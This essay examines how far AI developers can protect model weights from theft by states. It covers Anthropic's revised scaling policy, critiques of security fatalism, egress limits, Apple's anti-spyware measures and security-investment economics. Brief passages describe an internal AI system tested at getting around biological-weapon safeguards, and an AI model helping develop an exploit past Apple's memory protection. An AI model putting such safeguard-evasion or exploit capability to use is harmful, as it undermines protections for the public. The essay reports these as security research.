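In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the report's lead author, later proposed a two-to-three-year government programme under the White House. Government agencies would share protective technology they have so far kept to themselves, and fund secure chips and methods for proving that software has no dangerous flaws. Every quarter the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems with the methods of a real adversary. The government would first build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them,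 and then a full data centre for tens of billions of dollars. It would own the data centre and run it with private partners. Nevo wants the United States to have the option of SL5 ready, and argues that preparing the option would not in itself slow AI down.

RAND's "currently not possible" means that no company can buy SL5 today or build it alone. This is much weaker than the impossibility claim. How long it remains true also depends on when someone starts the work. A three-year programme begun in 2024, when RAND published its report, could have finished in 2027.

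Another problem with Anthropic's use of the remark is that it concerns SL5, while the level Anthropic recommends to the industry is roughly SL4, which RAND never calls impossible. SL4 is still hard to reach. It requires "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it and which was not ready for large-scale use in 2024. RAND also warns that SL4 requires far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. These are good reasons why a company might not want to commit to SL4 unless others do too, but they concern the sacrifices and time involved, and the remark about SL5 isn't evidence for them.

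### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who stresses that he speaks only for himself, sees no plausible way for Anthropic to withstand state programmes within about two years except by pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or by prioritising security so heavily over everything else that the effect would be similar. For instance, it might have to offer its models only in a few very limited settings.

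An exchange below his post helps explain why. One reader pointed out that the American government was using Claude to process classified information, and thought that a system safe enough for that must be safe enough for the weights. Others answered that the government's copy might well be secure, but the same weights were also stored in data centres connected to the internet. Anthropic could remove those copies only by giving up its consumer product and, as one of them put it, 99% of its income. RAND likewise warns that a thief will take the copy with the worst protection. The reader then asked about a model that the company kept for its own research. The reply was that putting the necessary buildings and equipment in place would still delay the company's training for months, if not years.

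Karnofsky next argues that Anthropic should not accept such a delay on its own. Some rivals are not far behind and would take advantage of a pause. He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting, because Anthropic might be unable to prove either that its models were safe or that they were dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused on evidence like this would seem to be raising a false alarm.

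Much of Karnofsky's case therefore rests on a judgement about pausing. This is a version of the affordability claim in which a developer would mostly give up time. Someone who thinks a long pause would be worth it can accept everything he believes about spies and still reject version 3.0.

His third argument is about motivation. ASL-3 was a goal that Anthropic could reach with effort, and it got busy departments with other priorities to work together. It led the company to build up its security capacity and cap how fast data can leave its systems. Nothing similar happened with ASL-4, whose goals seemed "daunting and abstract". Staff could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste a lot of resources, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he tries to beat his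 own record than when he tries to beat the world record.

A little arithmetic shows how a distant goal can lose its pull. Suppose that missing a public goal would embarrass a company as much as losing $100 million, and that an extra push on security costs $10 million. If the push raises the chance of meeting the goal from 40% to 80%, it is worth 0.4 × $100 million = $40 million to the company. If the goal is so far away that the push raises the chance only from 1% to 2%, it is worth $1 million, and the company won't bother. The push might have improved security just as much in both cases, but an all-or-nothing goal gives no credit for getting closer. (The numbers are invented.)

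This part of the defence is also some of the best evidence for the critics of fatalism. Karnofsky, writing from inside Anthropic, says the company worked with less urgency because protection against states seemed out of reach. He concluded that it needed different goals, but it could also have kept the old goal and divided it into steps that people believed they could reach.

He adds that the old policy put pressure on how the company judged its own models. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly and done little for the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models fell short of the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

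Finally, Karnofsky questions whether model weights should come first. He worries that Anthropic's focus on them led it to neglect many small, dull improvements that would help against many kinds of attackers. He used to emphasise weights too, and says that learning how hard it is to stop the strongest attackers has affected his priorities. Here a low expectation of success does become a reason to do less about one kind of theft. That is sensible if the effort moves to something more useful, but it would be fatalism if the company simply spent less. Many of the dull improvements would also hinder spies.

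### What the critics replied

Some critics thought that Anthropic had admitted far too late that it could not stop state hackers. One commenter with an amateur background in computer security had been telling the company's staff this, and predicting that they would change the ASL-4 standard before they had to meet it. By this account, the staff replied that Anthropic was on track and that the commenter should defer to its head of security. The commenter thought the company's promise had also misled outsiders. Some of them wanted the United States to beat China to powerful AI, and when the commenter warned that China would just steal it, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. If this account is right, Anthropic did more harm by making that commitment than by later admitting it could not keep it.

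Another commenter wrote that the case for version 3.0 "centrally rests on fatalism", meaning fatalism about the race to build advanced AI rather than about theft. In the commenter's view, Anthropic treats the race as something that happens to it, although it is one of the leaders. Karnofsky replied that he didn't believe the race was inevitable, and that a stricter commitment isn't always a safer one. Still, the two kinds of fatalism are connected, since security against states looks impractical largely because Anthropic expects that nobody else will slow down.

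The same commenter was alarmed that staff had felt pressure to play down the risks, and found it strange that the company responded by removing the consequences of finding a high risk. A third commenter was astonished at how few people mentioned the money the company's leaders stood to make once it went public.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, tried to judge the new policy as if there had been no earlier one. He called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic wants developers to make strong arguments that they are safe, but for now it judges the strength of its own arguments, and it can change the policy whenever it likes, so everything depends on trusting the company. Mowshowitz also concluded that if the industry list is what it takes to keep people safe, then by Anthropic's own account its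 shorter list is not enough. He expected Anthropic to try very hard to follow the rules it wants for everyone, at least while it is ahead.

Karnofsky could answer that a rule that can't be met helps nobody. But outsiders see only that a company found a standard too hard and lowered it, so they can't tell whether the change was an honest correction or an excuse.

### How to tell them apart

Whether the admission is honest or resigned should show in what the company does and publishes alongside it. An honest "we can't" is usually a forecast of what will happen if the company does or does not make a certain effort. Karnofsky makes such a forecast when he says that Anthropic will not be able to withstand states within two years unless it does something close to stopping. But he describes only the two extremes, and neither he nor Anthropic estimates how much security would improve with three months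 of delay or a tenth of the company's computing power.

Version 3.0 does best at publishing the gap between the protection the company has and the protection it thinks necessary, because it lists both and anyone can compare them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps both lists, and requires the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models make its own contribution small. Readers still have to guess whether Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for every danger. It writes that it does for some of them, but for automated AI research it writes only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risks. Mowshowitz infers from differences like this that the company does not expect to meet the standard where it doesn't say so. Anthropic could have spared readers the guesswork by writing that it doesn't expect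 to reach SL4 in time.

The next thing to look for is a plan with a price, money and dates. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it introduced with version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) does give dates. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording of goals that the company has finished or changed, so readers can check what became of them. These are the ones that bear most on security:

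| Goal | First target | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three moonshot projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Find out how research would work under extreme security, and list the parts, costs and time needed | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
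| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with new goals for data centres |

The goals are not binding. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop training new models if it fell short. Now, Karnofsky says, the company will be embarrassed, its leaders will be annoyed and performance reviews will reflect this. So far Anthropic has at least reported its delays. It postponed the trial of extreme security in May so that the same people could work on the long list of improvements, which it thought would do more good.

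But the dates look late given Anthropic's own forecast. It thinks AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and such a model would be an obvious target for a state. The deadline for the long list of improvements is July 2027. Anthropic hopes to finish early, but the list covers only general improvements and gives no date for reaching SL4.

The moonshots also did less about theft than their name suggests. Checking which weights produced an answer helps to detect tampering with a model but not copying. In February, Anthropic's list of possible projects included a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout its research. The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that this technology was the next big step in protecting weights. Anthropic did not choose the study as one of its two projects, though it may be working on confidential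 computing elsewhere. In October it removed the moonshot goal from the Roadmap as completed, and it has not published what the trial of extreme security found about costs and timelines.

One of Anthropic's goals outside weight security shows how a more exact target can help. The company wanted an internal system that was better at getting around its biological weapons safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for doing so. It tested the system on eight questions against three generations of safeguards, and in all 24 cases the system did at least as well as the best human. The company finished this work almost three months early. Nobody can measure resistance to spies as precisely, but a target of "a strong majority" of a list lets a developer put off the hardest items.

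A company that sincerely believes it can't do something alone should also say what help it needs and ask for it. Anthropic has said in general terms that the higher levels of security take collective action, and in July it published a framework for policymakers. It promised two more policy papers in October, one about outside evaluators inside AI companies and one about controlling the pace of AI development. The second could matter a good deal for security, because Karnofsky thinks Anthropic lacks time, and a slower pace for everybody would provide some. But neither goal includes the secure data centre, the government's protective technology or the test attacks in Nevo's proposal. If Anthropic has asked for these in private, the public can't know to give it credit.

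The last sign of honesty is that the company is testing whether its forecast is wrong. The evidence for Anthropic is strongest here. In May it wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that networks cut off from the outside world were feasible within one to two years. Instead of cancelling the project, as a fatalist would have, it built prototypes of such environments and ran real tasks in them to measure how much slower the work became. By October it had begun using some of the necessary controls and planned "in the near future" to answer requests with models running in isolated environments.

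This is still far from SL4. The company built the prototypes without the matching physical security, and running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing research that way. But the company gave the pessimistic forecast a fair test, then planned to do something it had doubted was practical. Karnofsky's own forecast can also be proved wrong. If a leading developer reaches SL4 by early 2028 without anything like a pause, he was too pessimistic.

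On the whole, Anthropic's admission looks more like honesty than resignation. The company publicly disclosed the gap and kept investigating how to close it. It is much less convincing on what closing the gap would cost, when that would happen and exactly what the government should do. A company content with its current security could leave out the same details.

### When honesty costs more than silence

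Critics have said so much about Anthropic partly because it publishes so much. Nevo complained that OpenAI's framework didn't commit the company to any concrete security measure or benchmark, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company with no definite standard never has to lower one in public. If critics are harshest toward the company that admits a weakness, other companies will learn to be vague.

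They may also learn to exaggerate, which would be worse. Suppose that a theft would do $20 billion of harm and that a government programme costing $5 billion would halve the chance of it. If the true chance is 80%, the programme avoids an expected $8 billion of harm and is well worth the money. If the company boasts that the chance is only 20%, the programme seems to avoid just $2 billion, and a government that believes the company will turn it down. The people who trusted Anthropic's old promise to keep out China made a mistake of this kind. An admission that states could get in gives little away by comparison, since the states probably know it already. (Anthropic blacks out parts of its Roadmap that might help an attacker.)

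Karnofsky argues that the company will find it easier to be honest about risk now that an honest answer no longer forces it to stop. Mowshowitz, despite his objections, agrees that this makes its risk reports more likely to be complete. But if developers could earn praise just by announcing that they can't stop a state, they would all announce it and wouldn't have to do anything more.

Karnofsky expects regulators to conclude from version 3.0 either that companies don't mean what they recommend, because they won't do it themselves, or that governments can't leave the problem to companies. He thinks both are mostly true. The practical answer for critics is to judge the admission and the effort separately. They can give Anthropic credit for printing its two lists side by side and still press it to say when its own security will reach SL4.

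## What does protection achieve if it cannot be certain?

Critics of fatalism still need evidence that more effort makes theft less likely, delays it or reduces the harm it does. Nobody can measure this directly for model weights, because no company publishes a record of attempts to steal them. The best indirect evidence comes from what happened to other valuable secrets and from Apple's long effort to make spying on iPhones more expensive.

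### Brundage's case against "security doomers"

Miles Brundage agrees with the pessimists on several points. In 2025 he wrote that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept a security measure that halved its speed. He also accepts that American AI companies couldn't require security clearances for everyone, because they depend on many foreign researchers. He expects most research ideas to leak, since a person can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. He argues only that developers could keep thieves away from the weights of the few models that matter most.

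Weights suit this aim because they are large. Brundage writes that copying out a trillion of them by hand, at one a second, would take hundreds of thousands of years, though the correct figure is about 32,000. Almost nobody needs the file itself, either, because researchers can question a model, test it and even train it a little further through an interface that never gives them the weights. RAND chose to study weights partly for this reason. A model's architecture is much harder to keep secret, because many engineers have to know it and any of them could leave with it memorized.

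This point holds better for people than for machines. Thiergart and colleagues list three kinds of work that need direct access to the weights: training, answering requests, and research into the model's inner workings. A developer could let only a handful of people read the file and still have to guard thousands of chips that hold parts of it.

Brundage next argues that people do keep secrets of comparable value. A web browser can verify that it has reached a bank's real site because an organisation called a certificate authority has vouched for the site with a digital signature. These signatures depend on the authority's root key, a secret number that would let a thief impersonate many websites. Brundage points out that such keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet they routinely stay safe while much of the world relies on them.

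But a root key is tiny and rarely needed, so its owner can lock it in a tamper-resistant box with no network connection. Signing keys in constant use are more like weights, and they have a worse security record. In 2023 Chinese state hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, and Microsoft could not establish for certain how they had got it. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. A weights file of several terabytes is much easier than a key to notice on its way out, but much harder to keep in a tamper-resistant box.

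Brundage's other example is nuclear weapons. Nobody has ever set off a stolen one in a city, though some people want to. Governments have managed this while keeping the weapons ready for use, so something can be both useful and secure. However, a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with a warhead. The most likely thieves of a warhead are also terrorists, who are much weaker than a leading intelligence service. The bomb's design is the part of the nuclear programme most like a computer file, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed it to the Soviet Union in 1945. But he could carry it in his head and in a few pages of notes, which nobody could do with a frontier model's weights. Weights are as easy to copy as a design but almost as hard to smuggle out as an object, so the comparison with nuclear weapons is about half right.

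Finally, Brundage argues that companies needn't each pay for all of their own security. He wants governments and philanthropists to support confidential computing, as well as free, well-documented software that lets a company's staff use and adjust a model without being able to copy it. Companies share many of the same tools, so one good design could serve several of them. Security can also save time, as with single sign-on, which replaces many passwords with one login and is safer and more convenient.

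Sharing reduces the expense of inventing a safeguard much more than the burden of working under it. A researcher who waits an hour for permission to run an experiment loses that hour no matter who paid for the software. Brundage's argument therefore weakens the affordability claim but doesn't refute it.

Brundage's standard for success will also get harder to meet. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than making a similar one. He put the cost of Stuxnet at around a billion dollars and expected training runs to cost more than that soon. A billion-dollar theft makes no sense for a model that cost $200 million to train, but it would be a bargain for one that cost $5 billion. A state that can't get enough chips to train its own model might pay even more.

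### What a limit on outgoing data buys

Limits on outgoing data, called egress limits, can make a theft take far longer. Sending two terabytes takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 18.5 days if the connection is limited to 10 megabits per second.

The extra days help only if somebody notices the copying. To use invented detection rates, suppose the defenders have a 20% chance of spotting it on any given day. A thief who needs 27 minutes then gets away unnoticed 99.6% of the time, and one who needs 18.5 days only 1.6% of the time. But if the thief is careful enough to bring the daily chance down to 2%, the slow copy succeeds 69% of the time. A limit of this kind therefore helps a company much more if it watches its outgoing traffic closely and can cut the connection at once.

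Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" when it announced them in May 2025. It hoped to lower them over time until even someone who had already got deep into its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. The work also required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect and respond to other problems.

Thiergart and colleagues want a stricter version, in which hardware enforces the cap and the cap is low enough that copying the weights would take too long to be worthwhile, even if nobody noticed. Stretching the theft of two terabytes over a year would require a cap of about half a megabit per second. The draft standard assumes that the model is much larger than the output people need from it, and calls for other controls where that isn't so.

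Whether a company can work under such a cap depends on how many people use the model. One person reading the model's answers needs roughly 200 bits per second, at about six characters a word and four words a second.

| People reading at once | Connection they need | Time for two terabytes to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 0.5 megabits per second | About a year |
| 50,000 | 10 megabits per second | About 18 days |
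| 1 million | 190 megabits per second | About 23 hours |

So a very strict cap could suit a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, but not a popular chatbot. But in-house use is growing too, because AI agents can produce much more text than anyone reads. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping a model's long working notes inside the protected area and sending out only the results.

Compression would help too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than ten gigabytes, however they got in. Ordinary language generally compresses much better than weights do, so compressing the answers lets a company tighten the limit without cutting off its users. If compression made text ten times smaller, a million readers would need only 19 megabits per second, and a thief would need almost ten days instead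 of one. The paper also proposes that the most capable models send out no free text. Each would answer a limited number of short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the reply.

An egress limit does not keep intruders out of the building or the network. Someone who gets in could still use the model where it is, tamper with it, or take something small, such as code or a research plan. The limit also protects only the copies of the weights behind it.

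### Gains short of certainty

A defence that will probably fail against the best attackers may still stop the others. Suppose that eight criminal groups and lesser states each have a 20% chance of stealing a model within a year, and two leading states each have a 50% chance. If better security stops the first eight but does nothing against the leading states, the expected number of thieves with a copy falls from 2.6 to 1, and none of them is a criminal group that might sell the model to any buyer. A fatalist might call this no real improvement because the chance of at least one theft only falls from 96% to 75%, but that chance doesn't measure how many thieves get the model or who they are.

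Security can also delay a theft until it matters less. Suppose a model's abilities will be freely available elsewhere in a year. If the chance of theft is 20% each month, the model has a 7% chance of getting through the year without being stolen. If the monthly chance is 5%, that rises to 54%. The thief may eventually get the weights in either case, but they will be worth little after the year is up.

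Detecting a theft is useful even though the developer can't get the weights back. If the developer stops the copying halfway, the thief gets only part of a file, which is worth far less than the whole. If it discovers the theft just afterwards, it can warn its government and the makers of software the thief could use the model to attack. It can also find the security flaw before the thief returns for the next model.

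Making theft harder helps too, since even leading states have to choose their targets. Jeffrey Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, thought that SL4 might be enough for a company ranked 400th on China's list of targets. A leading AI developer is probably near the top of that list, so SL4 may not protect it, though its older models may rank lower.

Ladish also offered some informal evidence that security work helps. He asked the audience of his 2024 talk who had noticed a security problem on their own computer in the past year, and very few people raised their hands. He thought half would have in 2000. Microsoft, Google, Apple and others had since made ordinary computers much safer, and hacking everyone in the room had become more expensive even for a state. The show of hands may overstate the improvement, since modern spyware is harder to notice than the pop-ups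 of 2000. Ladish added that attackers' skills had kept up with the better defences, at great expense. By this account, two decades of work by software companies protected most people from most attackers, but a leading state could still hack a chosen target.

### What Apple did about commercial spyware

Apple's record since 2021 is a better test, because the company set out to stop attackers who pick their targets and spend millions on them. That year, Matthew Green complained that people were excusing Apple too easily for letting the Pegasus spyware into fully updated iPhones.

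The next summer Apple announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for the "very few" people whom spies might single out. Fortune (2022) reported that it turns off convenient features that hackers had used to get in, including email attachments and link previews. A company that isolates its data centre likewise gives up convenience to leave attackers fewer ways in.

According to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026), Apple said in March 2026 that it knew of no successful attack by commercial spyware on a device in Lockdown Mode. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty International's security lab, had seen no evidence of one either. The headline goes further than both statements, since neither Apple nor Amnesty can count undetected attacks. Spyware companies may also have passed over Lockdown users for easier targets, which would protect those users just as well.

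In November a team of hackers demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of removing Apple's restrictions from an iPhone, that keeps working with Lockdown Mode on. It also survived a software update, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026). In *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, Adorno (2026) thought this raised questions about Apple's toughest setting. The demonstration shows that the setting can fail, but it doesn't overturn the March statements, because people usually jailbreak a phone they are holding, whereas spyware has to get into a stranger's phone from a distance without the owner noticing.

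Apple's second measure took five years and required new chips. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, published in September 2025, explains that all known spyware of this kind exploits errors in how programs use memory, such as writing past the end of the space a program has reserved. With the new protection, the phone gives each small block of memory a secret tag and shuts down any program that tries to reach a block without the matching tag. Unlike Lockdown Mode, the protection is always on, and the user doesn't notice it.

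Apple had its own team of hackers attack the design from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to make chains of flaws from real spyware work again on the protected system. It failed with every chain, even when it replaced the flaws that no longer worked with newly discovered ones. Apple was testing its own design, so the result isn't independent. It wrote that there was "no such thing as perfect security" and that it wanted to make spyware immensely more expensive to develop and maintain.

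The commercial spyware business continues. TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026) reported that Apple was warning users in 110 countries about such spyware in November 2026. To settle whether Apple has achieved its aim, we would need to know whether attacks are succeeding less often or costing more, and a count of warnings doesn't measure either. On the public evidence, Apple has made some kinds of attack much harder, but its customers are still being attacked.

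Apple can spread the cost of protection over hundreds of millions of phones, while an AI developer has only a few models worth this much trouble. But a developer's data centre is harder to practise on than an iPhone, which anyone can buy and try to break into for months. A thief can't buy a copy of the data centre, and rehearsing on the real one might give the thief away.

### When spending little is rational

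A company need not buy more security just because there is evidence that security works. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) calculated how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information and found that a very vulnerable firm may be right to spend nothing extra.

In their model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds nothing to its present security. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all. The firm chooses an amount z to spend, and a is a measure of how effective the spending is. In one version, the chance of a breach after spending z is

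v^(az + 1).

Since v is below 1, a higher power makes it smaller. Spending z brings the firm a net gain of

(v − v^(az + 1)) L − z.

Differentiating the first term at z = 0 gives the value of the first dollar spent, −a v ln(v) L, where ln is the natural logarithm. This value is positive because v is below 1, which makes ln(v) negative. Each further dollar achieves less than the one before, so if the first brings less than a dollar of benefit, the firm should spend nothing.

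If aL = 5, a firm with v = 0.5 gets $1.73 back from its first dollar and should invest. A firm with v = 0.9 gets back only 47 cents and should not, although it is in much greater danger. This is because each increase of 1 in az multiplies the risk by v again, which halves the first firm's risk but cuts the second's by only a tenth.

Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its divisions. So many employees, bankers and business contacts know about the plan that watching them all would cost more than the secret is worth. An AI company that gives thousands of people and machines access to its weights may be in a similar position, though it can improve its position by giving access to fewer of them.

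The firm with v = 0.9 need not be fatalistic. Even in this version of the model, it could bring its risk as close to zero as it liked by spending enough. It spends nothing because the improvement costs too much relative to what it stands to lose, as in the affordability claim.

That conclusion depends on the size of the loss and on the formula used, and its assumptions about both may not hold for model weights. Under that formula, when v = 0.9, the first dollar spent on security pays for itself once aL exceeds about 10.5. Gordon and Loeb also analysed a version in which spending z cuts the risk to v/(az + 1)^b, with b at least 1. When b is 1, spending enough to bring az to 1 halves the risk, however high it was at first, and a more vulnerable firm should spend more. The table sets a at 1 per billion dollars and b at 1.

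| Starting risk | Loss the firm counts | Formula for the risk | Return on the first dollar | Best extra spending | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5 billion | v^(z + 1) | $1.73 | $0.79 billion | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | $5 billion | v^(z + 1) | $0.47 | Nothing | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | $20 billion | v^(z + 1) | $1.90 | $6.07 billion | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | $5 billion | v/(z + 1) | $4.50 | $1.12 billion | 0.42 |

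The second and third rows could describe the same AI company, which would lose $5 billion in a theft that did another $15 billion of harm to everyone else. The company would spend nothing on protection if it counted only its own losses, but about $6 billion if it counted all the harm. That spending would reduce the expected harm by $8.5 billion.

In both versions of the model, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) notes that mathematicians later extended this limit to many other formulas, while other researchers found cases in which it fails. The limit gives an AI company little reason to spend sparingly. If the company has a 90% chance of losing $20 billion, 37% of its expected loss is about $6.6 billion.

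Gordon and Loeb didn't intend the model for catastrophes or assets that matter to a whole nation. They assume that a firm cares only about average results, but most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster. They also treat the chance of an attack as fixed, but a spy service can choose its targets and how hard to attack them. The recommended spending is generally substantially higher in models where the attacker responds to the defence.

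Much of the protection against states reduces the risk only once it is complete. Perhaps the most misleading assumption about it is that every extra dollar helps a little. Suppose that $1 billion buys half of a sealed data centre and achieves nothing, while $3 billion buys a complete one and cuts the risk of theft from 0.9 to 0.2. With $5 billion at stake, the complete one avoids an expected loss of $3.5 billion, which is more than it costs, so it is worth building. A company that spent the first billion, saw no improvement and stopped would wrongly conclude that security doesn't work.

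Nobody has good data on which formula applies to a frontier developer. A fatalist in effect assumes that *a* is close to zero for attacks by states. The critics assume that it isn't, and that the many cheap measures companies have not yet taken are evidence of this.

### When both sides use AI

AI is changing these numbers quickly, and so far the attackers' progress is easier to see. In May 2026 the security firm Calif demonstrated the first public attack on the core of Apple's Mac operating system that gets past Memory Integrity Enforcement, a protection Apple had spent five years on. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the firm as saying that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped to find the two flaws the attack uses and to develop the attack. TechRadar reported that the work took five days.

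The contrast makes the protection look weaker than it is. The attack gives full control of a Mac to someone who already has access to an ordinary user account on it, whereas spyware like Pegasus gets into a phone from outside. Calif also gave Apple its report, which should help Apple fix the flaws. Tsai quotes one security specialist who still calls the protection a real improvement.

But the attack was one of many. Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI* attributed it to a wave of AI-assisted research that was finding flaws everywhere, and said that the Linux operating system had just had its worst week in years. This matters to AI companies because most large computing clusters run on Linux.

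Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* argues that AI is finding the same kinds of flaws as before, only much faster and more cheaply, so companies can no longer rely on repairing each flaw as it turns up. They need several layers of protection that together still work when one layer has a flaw. Intel has an interest in making this argument because it sells chips with such protections, but a simple calculation supports it.

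Suppose a company protects its model weights with four layers of defence, as RAND requires at SL4, and each layer contains 100 serious flaws. Attackers find some of these flaws, and defenders find and repair some. Whether attackers find a flaw is independent of whether defenders do. To steal the weights, a thief must find at least one unrepaired flaw in every layer.

| Situation | Flaws attackers find | Flaws defenders repair | Chance of a way through one layer | Chance of a way through all four |
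|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2% | 20% | 80% | 41% |
| AI on both sides, incomplete repairs | 50% | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| AI on both sides, thorough repairs | 50% | 99% | 39% | 2% |

In the middle row, the defenders repair far more flaws than before but are still much worse off, because the attackers have improved even more. They end up better off only if they find and repair nearly every flaw. The percentages are invented, and real layers often share software, so a single flaw may open several of them. Still, the example shows how AI could make theft nearly certain for a careless company and unlikely for a thorough one. Effort would then matter more than it did before, and fatalism would do more harm.

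Defenders have some advantages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a handful of technology companies, including Calif, so they could get a head start. A company can also search its own code, much of which attackers never see. The developer of the best hacking model is even better placed, because it can test its own systems with the model before anyone else has it. This lead lasts until rivals build equally good models or somebody steals the model, so protecting the weights also gives everyone else more time for repairs.

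After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a fix, test it and install it on machines that are busy training a model or serving customers. AI can do part of this work, but a company that won't interrupt a training run to install fixes gains little from finding flaws sooner. Fixing flaws also doesn't protect against an employee whom a spy service has recruited. AI may help there by reading access records that no human team has time to go through, but it can also help spies choose whom to approach.

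AI makes some defences more valuable because they don't depend on flawless software. An intruder with an excellent hacking model may get through four layers of security in an afternoon, but they still have to send two terabytes of weights over a cable that carries 10 megabits per second. If the hardware sets that limit and software can't change it, the copying takes 18.5 days however good the hacking was.

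## How can a developer expect theft and still work seriously to prevent it?

Evidence that security works will do little good if the people who could pay for it have given up. Public health campaigners have a similar problem. A smoker who reads that smoking kills may quit or may just stop reading, and psychologists have spent decades working out why.

### What frightened people do

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, pooled research on frightening health messages and found that people may respond by dealing with the danger, or by dealing with their fear through avoiding the subject or resenting whoever raised it. Strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also encouraged perceived efficacy, the belief that a protective measure works and that one can carry it out. Strong fear made people most defensive when the message did not encourage that belief.

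Later research only partly supports this. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok found only six experiments that varied the threat and the efficacy separately and measured what people then did. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only if efficacy was high. Other psychologists pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people, but counted attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour. On average, frightening messages had a fairly small positive effect of 0.27 standard deviations. Messages that included a statement about efficacy worked better, but those without one didn't backfire. The evidence that adding a remedy to a warning helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that a warning alone makes people give up.

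Perceived efficacy combines the belief that a measure works with the belief that one can carry it out, and the first may matter more. When researchers compared frightening messages, telling people that the measure works seemed to help, while telling them they could carry it out made no clear difference. If this applies to boards, evidence that a cap on outgoing data stops thieves would help directors more than assurance that they can impose one.

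Some evidence also comes from computer security. Allen Johnston and Merrill Warkentin (2010) showed people at a university warnings about spyware. The warnings affected their intention to use protective software, but how much depended partly on whether they thought the software worked and whether they felt able to use it. The experiment measured only intentions, which people often don't act on.

The psychologist John McClure studied fatalism about earthquakes. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, and many people conclude that nobody can prevent the damage either. McClure and colleagues gave participants different explanations for earthquake damage, and participants thought the damage was more preventable when they were told that it resulted from the buildings' design.

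Stories about espionage seldom blame the damage on the victim's weak security. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, lists more than a dozen feats of hacking and spying, such as taking over any iPhone with just a phone number and working out a password from the noise of a computer. The list shows what spies can do but hardly anything that the victims had neglected. The congressional report on the OPM breach comes closer to blaming weak security, because it describes the warnings that the agency's leaders ignored. Aschenbrenner does go on to describe the necessary defences, and writes that the size of the task "shouldn't lead to fatalism".

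None of these experiments involved a company choosing a security budget, so their results may not apply to one. A smoker who ignores a warning suffers most of the harm, but a company that loses its weights may suffer only a small part of it, so its directors could believe firmly in security and still refuse to pay for it. A company can also hire people to find out whether a measure works, which a frightened householder usually can't, but it can avoid an unpleasant subject by never commissioning a review. The nearest thing to direct evidence is Karnofsky's recollection that Anthropic's staff worked hard towards ASL-3, which they thought they could reach, and much less urgently towards ASL-4.

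### Protecting the weights and preparing for their loss

Even a company that isn't discouraged has to decide how to divide its effort between preventing a theft and limiting the harm afterwards. In the following example, a theft would do 100 units of harm. Better protection cuts the chance of theft from 0.8 to 0.5. Preparation, such as repairing software that the stolen model could attack, cuts the harm to 60. (The numbers are invented.)

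| Expected harm | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Without better protection | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.8 × 60 = 48 |
| With better protection | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 |

Protecting the weights avoids 30 units of harm if the company has not prepared for theft, but only 18 if it has. So a fatalist is right to say that preparing for theft makes prevention less valuable. If protection cost the equivalent of 25 units of harm, a company that had already prepared should not adopt it.

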